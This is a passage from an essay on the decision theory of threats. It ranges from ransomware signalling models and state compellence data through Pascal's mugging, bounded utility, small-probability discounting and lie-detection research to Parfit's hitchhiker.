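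Making false evidence more expensive can help the criminals. In one example, raising its cost from 2.5 to 7.5 raised the average criminal's payoff from 3.95 to 4.95. Criminals without the data stopped wasting effort on fakes, and victims paid real thieves more because they now believed them. With other values, the same change hurts criminals. If real evidence costs little, none of the five equilibria exists when the cost of false evidence is in a middle range. Liars would fake evidence that victims fully believed, but faking would not be worthwhile once every liar did it. The bluffing game had the same instability, which is why some of its players had to choose their moves at random.

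Meurs and colleagues also examined 452 attacks reported to the Dutch police or to a company that helps victims respond. In about half, they could not tell even with hindsight whether the attackers had taken data. In four cases they describe in detail, the criminals claimed to have taken data but offered no proof, and none of the victims was convinced. Two paid anyway because they had poor backups. None of the four victims' data appeared on the gangs' websites, although police officers said gangs sometimes publish only the data of large organisations.

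In two other cases the criminals sent lists of stolen files. One victim had backups but paid to prevent publication. The other judged from the list that the files were unimportant and refused to pay, and the gang published them. In a companion model, *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright add a second uncertainty, which is that attackers often can't judge what the data is worth to the victim. According to the summary in *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), attackers in the model who are unsure of this value earn less and demand smaller ransoms.

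### How often states' threats have worked

The largest body of evidence about threats comes from governments. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it didn't. The target fully complied in 87 of them, or 41.4 per cent. Demands that the threatener later achieved by fighting don't count as compliance. The dataset includes threats that now look insincere, because their targets often couldn't have known that at the time.

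Threats accompanied by a show of force, such as mobilising troops, succeeded 50 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for the rest. This fits the theory of costly signals. But governments that move troops probably care more about the dispute, and their targets may have known that already.

Public stakes predicted success less well. In Sechser's data, threats by democracies succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time and threats by other states 42.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, though political scientists have argued that democracies' threats should be more credible because voters punish leaders who back down. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to question both the theory that leaders gain credibility by making it harder for themselves to back down and the theory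 that they gain it by spending money in advance.

Strength doesn't seem to help either. States that outspent their targets on arms succeeded in 36.2 per cent of cases, compared with 59.6 per cent for those that didn't. One likely reason is selection, since governments choose whom to threaten and targets choose whether to let a dispute reach the point of a threat. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that weak or uncommitted states tend to drop out early, so those still resisting when a crisis escalates are unusually determined. Strength could therefore look useless among the remaining threats even if it had settled many disputes before anyone made a threat.

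Later researchers have mostly disputed how to interpret the cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann used the same 210 threats and concluded that having nuclear weapons did not make a state's threats more successful. Downes and Glaser replied that most threats by nuclear states have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They counted only ten nuclear threats of this kind since 1945, with a success rate of 30 per cent. With so few cases, a few judgements about how to classify them can change the result. Chamberlain, using a different dataset, put the success rate of American threats at 55 per cent during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. Sechser reclassified three of her eleven Cold War cases, which lowered the Cold War rate to 27 per cent.

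Even a perfectly coded success rate measures how often targets yielded, so it would not be an estimate of r. In the bluffing game, shopkeepers pay 20 per cent of the time although only 5 per cent of the letters are sincere. A better guide would be how often threateners attacked after a refusal. But targets are more likely to refuse when they suspect a bluff, so if their suspicions are at all accurate, that figure would be too low for threats in general.

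## Can a vast threatened harm make a tiny probability decisive?

The break-even probability, C/H, falls towards zero as the threatened harm grows. It was 5 per cent for 20,000 dollars of damage, but for 20 billion dollars it would be one in 20 million. Under this formula, the stranger can outweigh any doubt she might have by threatening a large enough harm.

No shop is worth 20 billion dollars, so he would have to threaten something else. Suppose he writes that he comes from another universe and will kill a quadrillion people there unless she sends him 1,000 dollars. She would pay 1,000 dollars to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance that a stranger dies, so she counts each death as a loss of a million dollars. She thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the letter is true and that paying would save everyone. The expected loss from refusing is then a tenth of a death, or 100,000 dollars,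 which is a hundred times what he is asking for.

Most people think she should throw this letter away. It is surprisingly hard to say why.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In what is now called Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that you should live as though God exists. If God does exist, you gain heaven, and if not, you lose only the time and effort you spent on worship. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite loss.

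The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible too, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. If each of them has some probability above zero, every way of living has an infinite expected utility, and the calculation can't choose between them. Even tossing a coin to decide whether to worship has an infinite expected utility, because half of infinity is infinity. (Whether a god would reward belief adopted for gain is a separate question.)

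In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, replaced the infinite reward with a finite threat. He imagined a man who demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger again.

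But the threatened harm is still finite, so half of it is less than the whole, and the objections about comparing infinities no longer apply. If paying makes the deaths even slightly less likely, the calculation favours paying.

Yudkowsky chose this number because it is short to write. Under Solomonoff induction, which formalises the idea that simpler explanations are more likely, a hypothesis's initial probability halves for each extra binary digit needed to write it as a computer program. Describing a man with magic powers would take a long program, so the hypothesis that he exists starts with a very low probability. But making the number of his victims enormous adds only a few symbols, so the harm can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would do whatever the calculation favoured, even where a person would laugh at the mugger.

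In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the story into a dialogue about a promise. A mugger threatens to shoot Pascal, then realises he has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to take Pascal's wallet now and bring back far more money tomorrow. When Pascal doubts that the mugger has the money, the mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal estimates a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would use them to keep any promise.

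Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it, and Pascal puts the odds that he will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 expected days, so Pascal gains 99 on average and hands over the wallet. He has already agreed that twice as many happy days are always twice as good and that he doesn't mind risk. The arithmetic would be the same for a threat of 1,000 quadrillion days of misery, if a day of misery is as bad as a happy day is good.

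Six years after his original post, Yudkowsky (2013) complained in *Pascal's Muggle* that Bostrom's number was too small to show the problem. He would give a random person less than one chance in a quintillion (a 1 followed by 18 zeros) of having such powers, which is low enough to make the offer a bad one. Ordinary scepticism of this kind cannot offset a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3.

### How fast belief has to fall

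Baumann (2009) replied to Bostrom in the same issue of the journal, in *Counting on numbers*. He described a game in which the first player names a number n, the second names a number m, and the second wins if m times 1/n is more than 1. The second player can always win. On this view, Pascal's mistake was to state his probability before he heard the offer. Baumann noted that Pascal had been more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he gave the mugger one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres but thought him much less likely to return with 20,000.

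So the shopkeeper could believe the stranger less as his claims get bigger. To see how much less, let h be H/C, the threatened harm as a multiple of the demand, and let s be zero. She should pay when r × h is more than 1. She is safe from threats of every size only if r is never above 1/h. The table shows the expected harm from refusing, as a multiple of the demand, under three rules for r:

| Threatened harm (h) | r = 1/h² | r = 1/h | r = 1/√h |
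|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | one trillionth | 1 | 1 million |

If r, the probability she assigns to his carrying out the threat, is 1/h², the expected harm shrinks as the threatened harm h grows. If r is 1/√h, the expected harm grows with h, even though she believes the threat less. If he threatens harm a trillion times as large as his demand, she is then 99.9999 per cent sure that he is bluffing, yet the expected harm is a million times what he wants. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post made the same point with a probability of one over the square root of 3↑↑↑3.

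Starting from a lower probability doesn't help if r still falls too slowly as h grows. If r were a ten-billionth of 1/√h, she should still pay once the threatened harm passed 100 quintillion times the demand, and the stranger can easily name a harm that large.

At exactly 1/h she breaks even on any single threat, but she can also imagine hidden beings who would punish her for refusing with 10 times the harm, 100 times, 1,000 times and so on. If each possibility adds 1 to her expected loss, the total has no limit, and refusing has no definite expected value. At 1/h², the same series adds up to about 0.11. Yudkowsky thought the unlimited total was the deeper problem, since it arises even if no mugger ever appears.

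*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a short post from 2010, objects to Baumann's reply. It argues that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount, so Pascal's belief should depend on how likely the magic is to exist, not on how much he is promised. A man who claims to own a million dollars is less believable than one who claims to own a thousand, but it is unclear why someone who can create universes would find a large one harder to create than a small one.

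This objection works if the shopkeeper gives some fixed probability, however small, to the claim that the stranger can and would carry out threats of every size. Then r never falls below that probability, and a large enough threat will make her pay. To avoid this, she has to give the claim a probability of zero. This is less dogmatic than it sounds, because she can still give every particular threat some chance of being real. If r is 1/h², for example, r is always above zero, but the chance that he would carry out every threat is zero.

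*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue to show another difficulty. Its Pascal puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1 in 1,000,000 × (x + 1,000), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day to him. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that 2ˣ other people are silently making Pascal the same promise. Pascal gives the boss's claim one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true. But if each promise is for 100 days, his expected gain is still about 115,000 days.

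Pascal can escape by making his probabilities fall exponentially, but the mugger accuses him of adjusting his beliefs to protect his wallet. The accusation is partly fair. Pascal had to change his original rule because it covered only the days promised by one mugger. He could have kept a rule that covered the total promised by everyone, but he would still have needed a reason to think it was true.

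### Why a bigger claim might be less believable

One possible reason is that liars can name any number they like. The stranger's demand is also evidence that he has no power over other dimensions, since, as Hiller and Hasan point out, someone with such power would hardly bother with a wallet. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks a being with that power is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary liar to write to her asking for 1,000 dollars. The letter then lowers her estimate from one in 10 quadrillion to one in 10 quintillion. But the stranger can make up for this by adding three zeros to the number of victims.

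A larger number can be additional evidence of lying, but it can lower r only up to a point. By Bayes's rule, r is the initial probability that a sincere being exists and sends exactly this letter, divided by the total probability of getting the letter from anyone. That total can't be more than one, so r can't be lower than the initial probability, however many liars there are. For r to fall as fast as 1/h, the initial probability must fall that fast too.

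The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall as the number of threatened lives grows, which Yudkowsky calls the leverage penalty. If the letter is true, a thousand trillion lives depend on what one shopkeeper does. Hardly anyone can be in that position, because for each person who decides the fate of N others, there are N who don't. Before she considers any evidence about which person she is, her chance of being the one who decides is about 1/N. The expected number of deaths is therefore about one, whatever number the stranger writes.

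If the threat were to make one person suffer for an enormously long time, there would be only one victim to count. Yudkowsky notes that the same reasoning can apply to points in a chain of causes instead of people. Such a life would consist almost entirely of moments of suffering, with very few moments when someone could prevent it.

The shopkeeper should still pay 1,000 dollars to prevent one expected death, because she counts a death as a million-dollar loss. Yudkowsky's mugger makes the same point when his victim puts the probability at exactly one over the number of lives, since saving one life on average for five dollars is a bargain. The shopkeeper therefore has to combine the leverage penalty with ordinary doubt about magic. If she also gives the stranger's powers one chance in 10 quadrillion of being real, her expected loss from refusing is about a ten-billionth of a dollar, and he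 can't raise it by writing a bigger number.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that someone who reasons this way could ignore overwhelming evidence. In his example, a man offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) Someone who reasons this way would refuse even after the man tore open the sky, because no experience a human brain could have would be strong enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. They would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that we could have a googolplex of descendants, since people alive now could affect whether those descendants ever exist.

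The objection doesn't apply to numbers that are only astronomically large. Yudkowsky estimates that the leverage penalty puts the odds against humans being responsible for the future of the galaxies within reach at about 10⁶⁸ to one. Overcoming those odds takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes take in far more than that every second.

Yudkowsky also found a partial answer for the larger numbers. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier when the man is honest, seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from one over N to a billion over N. Multiplied by N lives, that is a billion lives on average, so the victim should pay. The decision no longer depends on the size of the claim, only on the strength of the evidence. But the victim pays while believing that the money will almost certainly do nothing, which Yudkowsky found suspicious. He thought a sensible person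 who saw the sky open would instead ask whether the original odds had been wrong. He still knew of no better rule than combining the leverage penalty with a penalty for complexity, though he called the proposal weak and the problem wide open.

The objection hardly matters for the shopkeeper, because she has only a letter that anyone could have produced, and the stranger has shown her no hole in the sky.

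### Someone might punish her for paying

So far s has been zero, but paying might also lead to a catastrophe, and the calculation depends on r − s. Some hidden being might hate people who give in to extortion, and kill a thousand trillion people if the shopkeeper sends the money. If this is as likely as the stranger's story, the two possibilities cancel out and she should keep her 1,000 dollars.

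Hiller and Hasan defend a version of this reply, modelled on the many-gods objection. In their dialogue, a passer-by suggests that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused. They argue that the mugger succeeds by drawing attention to one remote possibility and not its counterparts. Pascal has no reason to expect more from the remote possibilities that favour paying than from those that favour refusing. Ordinary small risks have no such counterparts. If a man in an alley might hit you, you should step back, because doing so makes it less likely at every moment that he will.

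This works only if the two sides balance extremely closely. Suppose the harm is 10³⁰ times the demand and r is about one in 10 quadrillion. If r exceeds s by even one part in 100 trillion, she should pay. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger makes this reply and applies it to the tiny chance that any everyday act will lead to human extinction. This connects the reply to a wider debate about charity and long-term planning.

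An ordinary mugger's threat does give a reason to pay, because people who say "pay or I'll shoot" presumably shoot those who refuse more often than those who pay. If the stranger really has powers, his letter is probably at least a slight guide to how he would use them. Yudkowsky accordingly argues that even if help and harm were equally likely beforehand, hearing the mugger's offer would make them unequal. Hiller and Hasan answer that a demand for money is evidence against magic powers. But this only shrinks the difference between r and s, and threatening more victims can offset that.

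The symmetry argument is stronger for beings other than the stranger. If he is lying, the shopkeeper learns almost nothing from his letter about what anyone else with such powers would want. Some might punish people for paying and others for refusing. She has no reason to think these possibilities balance exactly, but she can't tell whether they favor paying or refusing, and together they may matter more than the tiny chance that the stranger is honest.

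So she doesn't know whether r − s is positive or negative. That undermines the stranger's claim that she ought to pay, but it doesn't show that she ought to refuse. If she puts numbers to her guesses anyway, even a slight difference between r and s will be decisive. A second letter, threatening ten times as many deaths if she does pay, could then reverse her decision, and a third could reverse it again.

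### A limit on how bad a harm can be

The problem may be how she weighs harms rather than what she believes. A bounded utility function would limit how much any outcome can matter to her. Suppose no outcome could be more than B times as bad for her as losing 1,000 dollars. Then no threat can justify paying 1,000 dollars when r is below 1/B, whatever number the stranger writes.

*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises a well-known argument for such limits by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If utilities had no upper limit, then for any probability, however tiny, some prize would be good enough that you should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even though you would die at once if you lost. Most people would refuse every such gamble. A limit on how bad things can get would protect the shopkeeper in a similar way.

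But the limit has to be low enough to let her refuse. At one chance in 10 quadrillion, she can refuse only if nothing is worse than 10 trillion deaths. If a more persuasive stranger raised her estimate to one in a billion, she could refuse only if nothing were worse than a million deaths. She would then have to treat killing a billion people as hardly worse than killing a million.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can be, since an extra year of misery seems no less bad when many others came before it. They also show that a limit can make a decision depend on distant events that the agent can't affect. If enough people suffered in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be close to the limit, and then an attack on the shopkeeper's town would hardly make it worse.

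A limit on how bad an outcome can be also makes some strange gambles worth taking. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a woman gets 10 billion years of suffering or an hour of pleasure (an example adapted from Beckstead and Thomas). She can add one second to the pleasure if she agrees that the suffering would last 10⁸⁰ years instead. If 10 billion years of suffering is already close enough to the limit, she should accept.

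*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an artificial agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone threatens to destroy paperclips across an infinite universe, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real is enough to make the agent give in. The agent might therefore want to change its utility function so that such threats no longer work. But by its present goals, the change would help only if it led to fewer threats, since otherwise the agent would just refuse demands that it now considers worth meeting.

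### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever the stakes. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. If the shopkeeper ignores probabilities below one in a million, she can throw the cosmic letter away however many people it mentions. She would still take the original threat to her shop seriously.

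The 2015 post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to find a principled cutoff below which probabilities can be ignored. It looks for probabilities that violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

A worse problem is that the rule depends on how she divides up the possible outcomes. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that the stranger will poison the town's water in the next hundred days. That is above her cutoff, so she should take it seriously. But if she treats a poisoning on each day as a separate outcome, each has about one chance in 10 million, which is below the cutoff, so she should ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any outcome can be divided like this, because it could happen in many slightly different ways.

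In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists further problems with excluding unlikely possibilities. Below the cutoff, the shopkeeper wouldn't care whether the stranger was threatening to break a window or destroy a city. She also wouldn't spend a cent to make the destruction of the city a thousand times less likely. And if she ignored two million separate threats, each with a one in two million chance of being real, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was real.

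Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It sets aside the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties, rather than judging each outcome separately. If the chance of something at least as bad as poisoned water is above the cutoff, dividing that chance into days makes no difference.

But under tail discounting, the number of people the stranger threatens still makes no difference just below the cutoff and counts in full just above it. If a conjuring trick raised her estimate from slightly less than one in a million to slightly more, he could then demand almost anything by threatening enough people. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise way of ignoring small probabilities either still lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate or leads to circular preferences, and that letting the cutoff vary with the context doesn't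 solve the problem.

### What it costs to refuse every such threat

Beckstead and Thomas's central argument explains why these difficulties recur. They imagine a devil who offers a dying man a series of trades, each of which multiplies his remaining years of happy life by ten and lowers his chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 he has almost no chance of living. They note that the same argument works for suffering, which is the version relevant to threats.

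A 99.9 per cent chance of suffering for ten years seems worse than suffering for one year for certain, and a 99.8 per cent chance of a hundred years seems worse again. Each step multiplies the duration by ten and the probability by 0.999, so after 50,000 steps there is less than one chance in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. If every step makes things worse, and if "worse" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then this remote chance is worse than a certain year of suffering. Someone who faced it should agree to suffer for a year to get rid of it, and a mugger could use the threat of it to demand that year of suffering.

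To refuse, she has to reject some part of the argument. She can say that at some step, making the suffering ten times longer but slightly less likely doesn't make things worse. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. A bounded utility function implies timidity once the disutility of the suffering is close enough to the bound. If she instead ignores probabilities below one in a million, she rejects the argument at about step 13,800. She could also deny that "worse" is transitive, an option Beckstead and Thomas mention but don't examine in depth.

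Someone who accepts the whole argument, a position called recklessness, must give in to threats of endless suffering as well as pay muggers who threaten vast finite harms. A chance of endless suffering is at least as bad as the same chance of any finite amount. If some finite amount at those odds is worse than a guaranteed year of suffering, endless suffering at those odds must be worse too. The mugger could therefore write "for ever" instead of using Yudkowsky's arrow notation to name a huge number, and any probability above zero would be enough, as in Pascal's wager.

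Recklessness also conflicts with simple principles about comparing gambles. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble that a reckless agent would value above every prize she could win from it, so whatever she won, she would want to trade it for another chance to play.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) suggests replacing expected utility with a weaker rule called stochastic dominance. An option dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and a better chance for some levels. Taken on their own, neither of the shopkeeper's options dominates the other, because refusing gives her a better chance of keeping all her money, while paying gives her a better chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

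Tarsney argues that the comparison changes once agents account for their uncertainty about the total value of everything else in the world. With enough of this background uncertainty, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value come to dominate their alternatives. The result doesn't extend to options that look better only because of sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs. The shopkeeper could therefore refuse the cosmic letter and still take reasonable risks elsewhere. But refusing doesn't dominate paying either, so the rule would also allow her to send the money.

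## Does detectable insincerity defeat the argument for yielding?

All the arguments for paying so far assume that the shopkeeper cannot tell whether the stranger means his threat, and that he does not care what she is thinking when she pays. Both assumptions could be false. If she can see that he is bluffing, she has no reason to pay. If he wants something she could fake, such as a promise or a change of heart, he may see that she is pretending and carry out the threat anyway. These objections need separate answers, because his bluffing lowers r, while her pretending makes yielding less safe.

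### Judging whether a stranger is lying

Suppose the stranger delivers his threat in person. Before judging his manner, the shopkeeper puts r at 6 per cent. Her break-even probability is still 5 per cent, so she should pay. If she then watches his face and decides that he is lying, should she refuse?

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. On average, these judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, because usually half the statements were lies.

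Suppose the shopkeeper is right 54 per cent of the time about sincere men and bluffers alike. Out of 10,000 visitors like this one, 600 would be sincere, and she would call 276 of them liars, along with 5,076 of the 9,400 bluffers. So 276 of the 5,352 men she called liars, or 5.2 per cent, would be sincere. Judging a visitor to be a liar would therefore lower r only from 6 per cent to 5.2 per cent, and she should still pay. If she were right 90 per cent of the time, r would fall to 0.7 per cent and she should refuse.

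People are better at recognising truths than lies. Bond and DePaulo's judges correctly classified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. With those figures, a verdict of "lying" leaves r at 5.03 per cent, so paying is still right, but only just.

The example is a close call because r starts so near the break-even probability. An accuracy of 55 per cent would have been enough to change her decision. When she starts out more worried, she needs to be a much better judge:

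| r before she judges him | Accuracy at which "lying" justifies refusing |
|---|---|
| 6% | 55% |
| 12% | 72% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

(These figures assume that she is equally accurate about both kinds of visitor. If she simply called everyone a liar, she would be right 94 per cent of the time when r is 6 per cent, but she would learn nothing.)

Knowing what to look for doesn't seem to help people much in spotting lies. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people which features of a statement distinguish lies from truths, then had them judge true and invented stories about bad experiences. Those who knew more of the reliable signs found the true stories slightly more credible, but they were no better at spotting the invented ones. Whether they watched a video, heard a recording or read a transcript made no significant difference, so the shopkeeper may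 have lost little by having only a letter. Bogaard and colleagues note, however, that structured methods for analysing the content of a statement sometimes reach about 70 per cent accuracy.

But most of this research is about ordinary statements, and threats may be different. Geurts, Ask and colleagues (2017), in *Eliciting information from people who pose a threat*, had 179 people make a threat that they either did or did not intend to carry out, then questioned them. The bluffers gave more detail about how they would do it, and they added more when the interviewer asked follow-up questions. In most other settings liars give less detail than people telling the truth, so a shopkeeper who took a lack of detail as a sign of lying could mistake real threats for bluffs and bluffs for real threats. Perhaps people who mean to act say less to protect their plans. Even if the finding holds up outside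 the laboratory, bluffers could learn to say less.

She might hire an expert. In *Assessing Threats of Violence*, Geurts, Granhag and colleagues gave three fictitious cases to 44 professional threat assessors, 44 students and 45 other people. All three groups judged each piece of information in much the same way, but the professionals asked for more relevant information. Because the cases were invented, nobody can say which group was more accurate. Still, an expert would probably be more useful for deciding what to find out about the stranger than for interpreting what he had already said.

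### Predicting what a stranger will do

The shopkeeper needs to predict what the stranger will do if refused, but even a perfect lie detector would show only what he intends now. After a refusal, he might back down from a threat he meant, or get angry and carry out one he had been bluffing about.

Psychologists have studied predictions of this kind with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who plans to defect therefore has a reason to seem cooperative. In an experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993), groups of three strangers talked for half an hour, knowing they would then play this game with each other. They predicted each other's choices better than chance.

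Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined that experiment with five later ones. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times higher when the partner cooperated than when the partner defected. One of the six experiments showed no sign that players could predict their partners' choices, and players generally overestimated how often their partners would cooperate.

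Odds like these would mean an accuracy of about 60 per cent if both kinds of mistake were equally common. A shopkeeper who could judge the stranger that well, and decided he was bluffing, could lower r from 6 per cent to about 4.1 per cent and refuse. But the players in those experiments talked face to face for 10 to 30 minutes and knew the game was coming. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) found that students who had chatted for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow could not predict who would defect on them.

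Better detection would also change who makes threats. In the earlier bluffing game, a bluffer gained 1,000 dollars if the shopkeeper paid and lost 250 if she refused. If shopkeepers refused everyone they judged to be bluffing and paid everyone else, bluffers would lose money once shopkeepers caught more than 80 per cent of them. Most bluffers would then give up, so a shopkeeper who still received a threat would have more reason to think it was sincere.

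Detecting insincerity would hardly help against a Pascalian threat. If the person threatened judges sincerity correctly 90 per cent of the time, a verdict of "lying" divides the odds that the stranger is sincere by nine. He can make up for this by adding a zero to the number of victims he threatens, unless she also believes him less as the number grows.

### Pretending to believe in God

In Pascal's wager, by contrast, the person who might be insincere is the one who yields. A common objection is that God would see through someone who believed only to win a reward. William James wrote in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that faith adopted after such a calculation would lack the inner soul of real faith, and that if we were in God's place, we would probably enjoy denying these believers their reward.

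Pascal anticipated part of this. His imagined reader accepts the argument but can't make himself believe. In the *Pensées*, Pascal tells him to copy people who once had the same trouble, who took holy water, had masses said and acted as if they believed until they did. On this view, the wager gives someone a self-interested reason to start practising a religion, and the practice leads to sincere belief by the time God judges it.

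William Lycan and George Schlesinger defended Pascal's wager in *You Bet Your Life* (1989) by arguing that although God may well refuse to reward a mere gambler, a gambler who follows Pascal's advice can become a genuine believer. Schlesinger argued elsewhere that wanting this reward is not ordinary greed, since only someone who had come to love God could enjoy it.

This answers the objection for people whose practice leads to sincere belief. It leaves open what the pretence is worth if someone goes to mass for forty years and still does not believe.

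Let p be the probability that God exists and rewards believers, and let V be the value of the reward. Let d be the detection rate, meaning the chance that God notices a pretence and withholds the reward because of it. Real belief is then worth p × V, and feigned belief is worth

p × (1 − d) × V

Suppose p is one in 1,000 and the reward is a million happy days. Real belief is then worth 1,000 days in expectation. If d is 99 per cent, pretending is worth only 10 days, which is too little to justify 50 days of tedious churchgoing. But if the reward were 10 million days, pretending would be worth 100 days, which is more than the 50 it requires.

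Imperfect detection therefore lowers the expected value of pretending, but a large enough reward can always offset this reduction. If the reward is infinite, pretending has infinite expected value at any detection rate below 100 per cent.

If d is exactly one, pretending is worth nothing however large the reward is. An all-knowing God would certainly notice the pretence, but d could still be less than one, because it also includes the chance that God withholds the reward, and a merciful God might reward someone who spent forty years trying to believe. If the pretender gives this even one chance in a billion, an infinite reward makes the expected value of pretending infinite. So the objection works against an infinite reward only for someone who is certain how God would treat pretenders, and people who take the wager seriously are usually uncertain about God.

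A penalty for pretending could also defeat the argument. If God imposes a penalty F on pretenders when the pretence fails, pretending is worth

p × [(1 − d) × V − d × F]

which is negative when F is more than V × (1 − d)/d. At a detection rate of 90 per cent, the penalty has to be more than a ninth of the reward. At 50 per cent, it has to be bigger than the reward. A fixed penalty won't be enough if the reward can grow without limit. If the reward and the penalty are both infinite, the sum has no definite value, and the calculation no longer recommends pretending (or advises against it).

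The same reasoning applies to a threatener who demands sincere worship. If he treats detected pretence as refusal, feigned worship averts only (1 − d) × (r − s) × H of expected harm. If H is large enough, that can still outweigh the drawbacks of pretending.

### Promising a reward in the desert

The stranger doesn't have this problem as long as he asks for cash, because 1,000 dollars is worth the same to him whatever the shopkeeper was thinking when she paid. He would have it if she could give him only a promise.

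The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and decision theorists now call it Parfit's hitchhiker. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver nearby would rescue him for a large reward, but the stranded man can't pay until he gets home. He also can't lie convincingly. He cares only about his own interests, and he knows that once he is home he will gain nothing by paying. He therefore can't convince the driver that he will pay, and the driver leaves him there. The driver is offering help rather than making a threat, but the victim of a threat who can only promise to pay has the same difficulty.

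Suppose the rescue is worth a million dollars to the man and the reward is 1,000. If the driver can read him perfectly, the man gains 999,000 dollars if he is the kind of person who would pay, and nothing otherwise. Honesty still does better when the driver is a much weaker judge. If the driver judges promises as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants judged statements, he believes 61 per cent of honest promises and 53 per cent of false ones. An honest man can then expect to gain about 609,000 dollars and a liar 530,000. The same weak ability hardly helped the shopkeeper, but it is enough to favour honesty whenever the rescue is worth more than about eight times the reward.

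In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier built a theory of morality around "translucent" people, whose intentions others can partly read. He distinguished them from transparent people, whom everyone can read, and opaque people, whom nobody can. He compared straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever benefits them most at the time, with constrained maximisers, who keep agreements with people they expect to do the same. Constrained maximisers can benefit from cooperating with each other, but they lose out when they mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of themselves.

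Whether constraint is the better disposition depends on how well people can read each other's dispositions. In Frank, Gilovich and Regan's game, a player earned 3 dollars for defecting on a cooperator, 2 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and the rest are straightforward maximisers. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 1 dollar. Compared with that, a constrained maximiser gains a dollar whenever she and another constrained maximiser recognise each other, and loses a dollar whenever a straightforward maximiser fools her. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 dollars each time he fools a constrained one. Constraint is then the better disposition only if constrained maximisers recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them.

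People who believe 61 per cent of truths and 53 per cent of lies are nowhere near that. Two of them would recognise each other only about 37 per cent of the time, if their judgements were independent. So people may be readable enough to make honesty worthwhile in the desert, but not in this game. (Reputation, which this calculation leaves out, gives people a further reason to cooperate.)

### Becoming someone who means it

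It can also be harder to threaten people who can read your intentions. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013) describes a superpower's leader who wants as few people harmed as possible. An enemy who can see her character is considering a nuclear attack, and only a sincere intention to retaliate might deter him. But if he attacked anyway, retaliating would only add to the harm.

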